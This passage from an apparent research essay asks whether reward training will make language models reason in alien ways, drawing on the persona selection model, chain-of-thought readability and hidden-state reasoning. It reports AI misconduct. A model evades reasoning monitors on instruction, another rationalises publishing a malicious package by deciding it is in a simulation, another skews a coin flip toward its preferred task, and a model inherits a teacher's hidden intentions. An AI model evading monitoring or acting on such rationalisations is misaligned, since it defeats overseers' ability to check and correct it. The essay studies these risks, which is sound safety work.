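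OpenAI has published too little about its training to separate these influences. The Astra system card says only that the model was trained on diverse data and learned to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a large reinforcement learning run for future versions but does not say how large. Two days before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes result, Pachocki wrote that the company was not prioritizing its models' performance in mathematics research specifically. This suggests that the result may owe more to general training than to training aimed at such problems, but it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

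To find out, researchers would have to give the model as it was before reinforcement learning the same tools and the same number of attempts. Wu and colleagues made such comparisons with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. For Navier–Stokes, this would mean running 10,000 agents for another 88 hours on an earlier version of the model, which only OpenAI could supply.

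## What follows for forecasts of alien minds?

Since only OpenAI could run that comparison, forecasts about how future models will think have to rest on arguments as well as experiments. A simple argument that their reasoning will stay familiar goes like this:

1. Reward reinforces only responses that the model samples.
2. A pretrained model samples human-like reasoning, because it learned from text that people wrote.
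3. Therefore, a model trained by reward will reason in human-like ways.

The argument describes the start of training well, but it draws a conclusion about the end of training. The argument could fail because the samples change during training, because human-like text can come from computation that is not human-like, or because familiar steps can combine into an unfamiliar line of reasoning.

### The samples change

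Each update changes what the model samples next, so a strategy that was out of reach at the start can later become common enough to reinforce. Whether this favors unfamiliar styles of reasoning depends on how often they succeed. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), which studies how RLVR affects a model's ability to play characters, notes that some styles produce more correct answers than others, so rewarding correct answers also selects for those styles. In one role-playing comparison, a model trained with RLVR seemed less convincing as a kindergartener than a model trained without it.

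On a single problem, this filter has a limited effect. When the KL penalty is weak, the ideal update makes each style's new share of responses proportional to its old share times its success rate. Suppose 99.9 percent of responses use an ordinary style that succeeds half the time, and 0.1 percent use an unusual style that always succeeds. The update raises the unusual style's share to only 0.2 percent, because the ordinary responses that succeed become more common too.

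The effect could build up across many problems. If the model carried its new mix of styles over to another problem, where the ordinary style again succeeded 50 percent of the time and the unusual style 100 percent, the odds of the unusual style would double again. After ten such problems, about half of all responses would use it. This assumes that the preference for the unusual style carries over completely and that the ordinary style gets no more accurate. In practice, reward would also improve the ordinary style, which would shrink the unusual style's advantage.

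### Human-like text from other kinds of computation

A model's written steps are an incomplete record of how it reaches its answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that reasoning models often reach the correct answer before they finish writing the steps.

Models' mistakes are another hint. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that models with advanced mathematical abilities have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which few people with those abilities would do. It attributes this to the model imitating a knowledgeable person while having gaps of its own, much as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. If that is right, the text's apparent author is human-like only in the way a character in a novel is.

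Researchers can also look inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. According to Marks and colleagues, autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training. One 2025 study found that under 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the hidden states of base models as accurately as in those of instruction-tuned models.

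This is good evidence that post-training reuses most of what pretraining built. But it doesn't show that what pretraining built resembles human thought, since pretraining scores a model only on its predictions. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the reuse look more complete than it is.

Some of an AI's internal organization may have a human parallel. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that patterns in part of Claude's computation are analogous to one prominent model of conscious thought (according to Bergmann, 2026, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*). This analogy is broad, so the procedures Claude uses could still be very different from human ones.

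### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar whole

Marks and colleagues give an example of an unusual system made entirely of ordinary parts. Suppose a model has learned to imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

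Reasoning procedures could combine in a similar way. In the grammar experiment, each macro replaced several familiar rewrites. If a model built macros out of other macros, with five steps in each, one line at the fifth level would replace 3,125 original steps. A person who knew the rules could still check that line, but might not be able to follow a long argument made of such lines. Experiments have found nothing close to this, and the model trained on Boolean circuits rarely saved even four lines.

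So the simple argument's conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A language model's written reasoning starts out human-like, and reinforcement learning moves it away from that only where a reachable series of changes keeps earning more reward. The computation inside the network is less constrained.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic defend a stronger form of continuity. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Anthropic's short version of the argument, *The persona selection model*, adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

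The theory explains why models fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people, and why this did not happen when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In the first case, the training seems to have changed what sort of character the model was playing. Someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code on request is just following instructions.

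Marks and colleagues give two reasons why post-training might stay within the range of learned characters. It may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing imitation of a goal-directed person may be easier than building goal-directed behavior from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. But a bat's wing and a whale's flipper work very differently despite sharing those bones, so the comparison also suggests that a procedure could develop from a human one without resembling it.

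They are unsure how much of a model's behavior the theory covers. At one extreme, the network only simulates characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has inscrutable goals and the Assistant is only a mask. In between, it might have a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

One of their experiments counts against the view that a trained model is purely a simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. Asked to continue the user's message, the model made the coin land on the preferred side 88 percent of the time and on the other side 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences therefore influenced text the Assistant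 was not supposed to be writing. That could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or just that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

More reward training could also weaken the theory. Marks and colleagues expect that greatly scaling up post-training would create more opportunities for behavior that belongs to no learned character. Their impression was that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

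### Would stronger reward training break the pattern?

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it would. In its example, a model has learned to imitate rude Larry, polite Bob and honest, clever Alice. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more like Bob and Alice, and weak RL might do the same. But the post argues that under strong RL "the persona frame completely breaks". Its main evidence is that RL can make a chain of thought less readable and less faithful, and choosing between Alice and Larry would not have that effect.

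This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because strange wording can express familiar steps, as Astra's shorthand did. The post also doesn't answer its own questions about where the change from selecting characters to something more alien would happen and how anyone could measure it.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for today's systems but argues that it will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No training text shows how such a system thinks. A model that became superintelligent through RL would need concepts that none of its learned characters had, so it would have to extrapolate.

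The post also suggests that much of how a model reasons has little to do with its character. A model can propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and pick the best. Its character affects which answers it proposes and which it picks, but RL can improve the loop, perhaps until it works more like the tree search in a game-playing program. A model could therefore keep a friendly, human-like character while its way of reasoning changed.

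One commenter replies that GRPO trains a model on its own luckier samples. If training reinforces the best of 1,000 responses, the model learns to do reliably what it would already have done one time in 1,000. A single round therefore stays close to the model's existing reasoning, but the changes can add up over many rounds. Another commenter expects the traits that post-training strengthens to persist, with no sudden moment when the model has to guess how a superintelligence would behave. Gradual change makes a sudden break less likely, but it doesn't limit how much the model eventually changes.

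### Why has reasoning stayed mostly in English?

Both sides have to explain why models still write most of their reasoning in ordinary language. One explanation is that current RL is too weak to move them far from pretraining. A correct answer doesn't require reasoning in English, so stronger RL might find a better way to reason.

Another explanation is that there is little to gain from a new language. People do not seem to reason better in Esperanto than in English, and a much better language for thinking might already exist if one were easy to design. On the other hand, specialists constantly invent terms, and a society that spent thousands of years studying only chess would probably talk about it in ways outsiders could not follow. This makes new words for new concepts more likely than a whole new language.

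Developers may also be keeping the text readable. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, participants disagree about what to conclude from Anthropic's models. According to one, Anthropic directly rewarded or penalized the chain of thought in earlier models but stopped with Claude 4.5, and the text stayed readable. That would fit the idea that a good starting point is enough to keep it readable. But the newer models first learned from the earlier models' reasoning, so they may have inherited the effects of those rewards and penalties.

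OpenAI's o3 is also an ambiguous case. Its published reasoning contained strings of repeated, meaningless words, which looked like a product of RL. One participant cites transcripts from before o3's safety training and says that the extreme repetition came mostly from safety training, whereas the earlier reward training had made words drift in meaning. Another replies that even those earlier transcripts were harder to read than the reasoning of other companies' models, some of which had probably received more RL.

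There is better evidence that pretraining makes unfamiliar codes hard to use. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, 2026) found that models reason better in ciphers that were common in their pretraining data, and that further training improves this ability only slowly.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If RL has been too weak to change the text much, more of it should make the text stranger. If ordinary language works well enough for reasoning, the text should stay readable even without pressure from developers. Models from different companies differ in their starting text, amount of RL and pressure from developers, so comparing them cannot settle which explanation is right.

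### Alien methods and alien goals

An AI could be alien in its methods or its goals. AlphaGo Zero had an ordinary goal, winning at Go, but found some moves that were new to professionals. A model could instead have an alien goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, and reason in plain English about how to achieve it.

Even that goal could come from human text. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that any part of its post-training encouraged this. Paperclips are a standard example in stories and essays about dangerous AI, so the model probably drew on those.

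Methods and goals can also change in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning when instructed to, but was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) describes models that "may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor". Good behavior in tests is incomplete evidence that a model has good goals, but it is stronger evidence of them than unreadable reasoning is of bad goals.

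Bad behavior can also come with familiar reasoning. *RL creates split personas* discusses a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. People rationalize in much the same way. The post argues that RL teaches a model to adopt whatever character and beliefs earn reward in a given context, including the belief that nothing is real. It predicts that newer models will also start to do this if developers give them more RL on tasks that reward cheating. The author is confident in this view but says it is far from proven.

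Reward affects goals less directly than it affects methods, because many goals can lead to the same correct answer. A model might solve a problem to help the user, to please the grader or to imitate a diligent student. If all three succeed equally often, the ideal update strengthens them equally, so their relative frequencies still depend on earlier training. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favor a single goal that applies in every context, such as doing whatever training selects for, because training would reinforce it more often than goals that help on only some tasks. A model could pursue that goal with ordinary problem-solving.

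*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* usefully distinguishes a model's motivations from its other features. Motivations describe the writer more than the situation, and they partly carry over from one environment to another. To find out whether a model has a certain goal, researchers therefore have to vary the situation and see what stays the same, rather than only read how the model solved one problem.

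*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes its strongest claims about goals. It argues that RLVR differs so much from how people learn and reflect that it would not lead a model to the values people would reach. Finding that models still check their work and backtrack would not rebut this argument, so the forecasts that follow are mainly about the methods and medium of reasoning.

### If developers spend more on reward training

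More reward training should move models further from their pretraining prior, especially if developers keep adding problems that familiar methods fail to solve. Nguyen and colleagues' longest run on hard problems and the late appearance of macros in the grammar experiment are moderate evidence for this.

There is much less evidence that the same process leads to procedures people would not recognize. Astra's written steps, for example, were broadly like those of its predecessor.

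A good test would be to give one model ten times as much reinforcement learning on hard problems. If experts could match nearly all of its new solutions to procedures it already used before the increase, the extra training would be improving the model without making its reasoning stranger.

### If tasks get longer

Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy between styles of reasoning. If one style gets each step right 98 percent of the time and another 99 percent, the first has a 13 percent chance of getting 100 steps right and the second has a 37 percent chance. Over 1,000 steps, the second style is about 26,000 times as likely to succeed. A slightly better way of keeping notes or avoiding errors could therefore become very valuable, even if it looked odd.

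But both styles almost always fail on 1,000-step tasks, so rewarding only completion of the whole task would rarely reinforce either. Developers can reward intermediate results, which makes learning easier but lets them decide which steps count as progress. Longer tasks may also put models in situations where human examples are little help. Marks and colleagues mention running hundreds of factories at once or working with data from industrial sensors.

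Longer tasks probably push models towards unfamiliar reasoning, but the support for this is mostly theoretical. The main direct evidence is AISI's preliminary finding that Astra's reasoning may become less readable late in long tasks. If models trained on week-long projects kept notes that a new human colleague could use, and those notes were as clear at the end of a project as at the start, that would count against the forecast.

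### If more reasoning moves into hidden states

This change would make the medium less familiar almost by definition, and it has partly begun. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki has acknowledged that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing".

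It is less certain that hidden reasoning will replace text. *What is neuralese?*, written in September 2026, reports that no publicly available model was known to reason this way instead of in text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that recurrent models are less efficient to train, that readable reasoning has commercial value and that models may need a lot of training to move away from natural language. But companies may weigh these drawbacks differently.

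To follow this change, outsiders need to know how many consecutive steps a model can compute without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this depth and recommends that companies publish the information needed. If greater depth did not improve performance on problems that require many dependent steps, hidden reasoning would matter less than the forecast assumes.

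It is much harder to predict whether the procedures would become unfamiliar too. Researchers would have strong evidence that a model was using a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar medium if they could translate its hidden states into ordinary steps, change one of those steps and correctly predict how the answer would change.

### If models keep learning from earlier models

Training on earlier models' reasoning preserves whatever style those models had. At first this tends to keep reasoning familiar, because the earliest reasoning models wrote much like people and developers can discard unreadable text. But it can also preserve oddities. One participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* suspects that later OpenAI models share o3's strange vocabulary because they learned from o3's reasoning.

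Goals may be harder to filter out of training data than words. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even though researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. Forethought expects that developers can correct specific, easily noticed behavior, but thinks broad attitudes could be hard to change quickly.

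There is good evidence that one generation of models can pass on its habits to the next, but nobody has shown whether oddities would build up over many generations. Researchers could test this by training a series of models, each on the previous model's successful reasoning, without filtering for style. If readers found the tenth model's procedures as familiar as the first's, the oddities would not be accumulating.

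### If training starts from reward

Removing human text from pretraining would do the most to encourage unfamiliar methods, because the model would have no human examples to start from. Self-taught Go programs only partly support this, since they also rediscovered standard human sequences of moves. Marks and colleagues accept that if a model trained without human text learns goal-directed behavior, that behavior cannot come from human personas.

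The evidence is weak for general reasoning, because developers would first have to find a source of frequent reward that could lead a system from random output to useful work. Until they do, the forecast concerns a kind of system that may not be practical.

The most informative evidence would come from an agent that learned mathematics or programming without any human examples. If it developed its own versions of checking, backtracking and working backwards, those habits would seem to come from the structure of the problems and not just from imitating people. That would weaken the case for expecting alien methods, even from systems trained entirely by reward.
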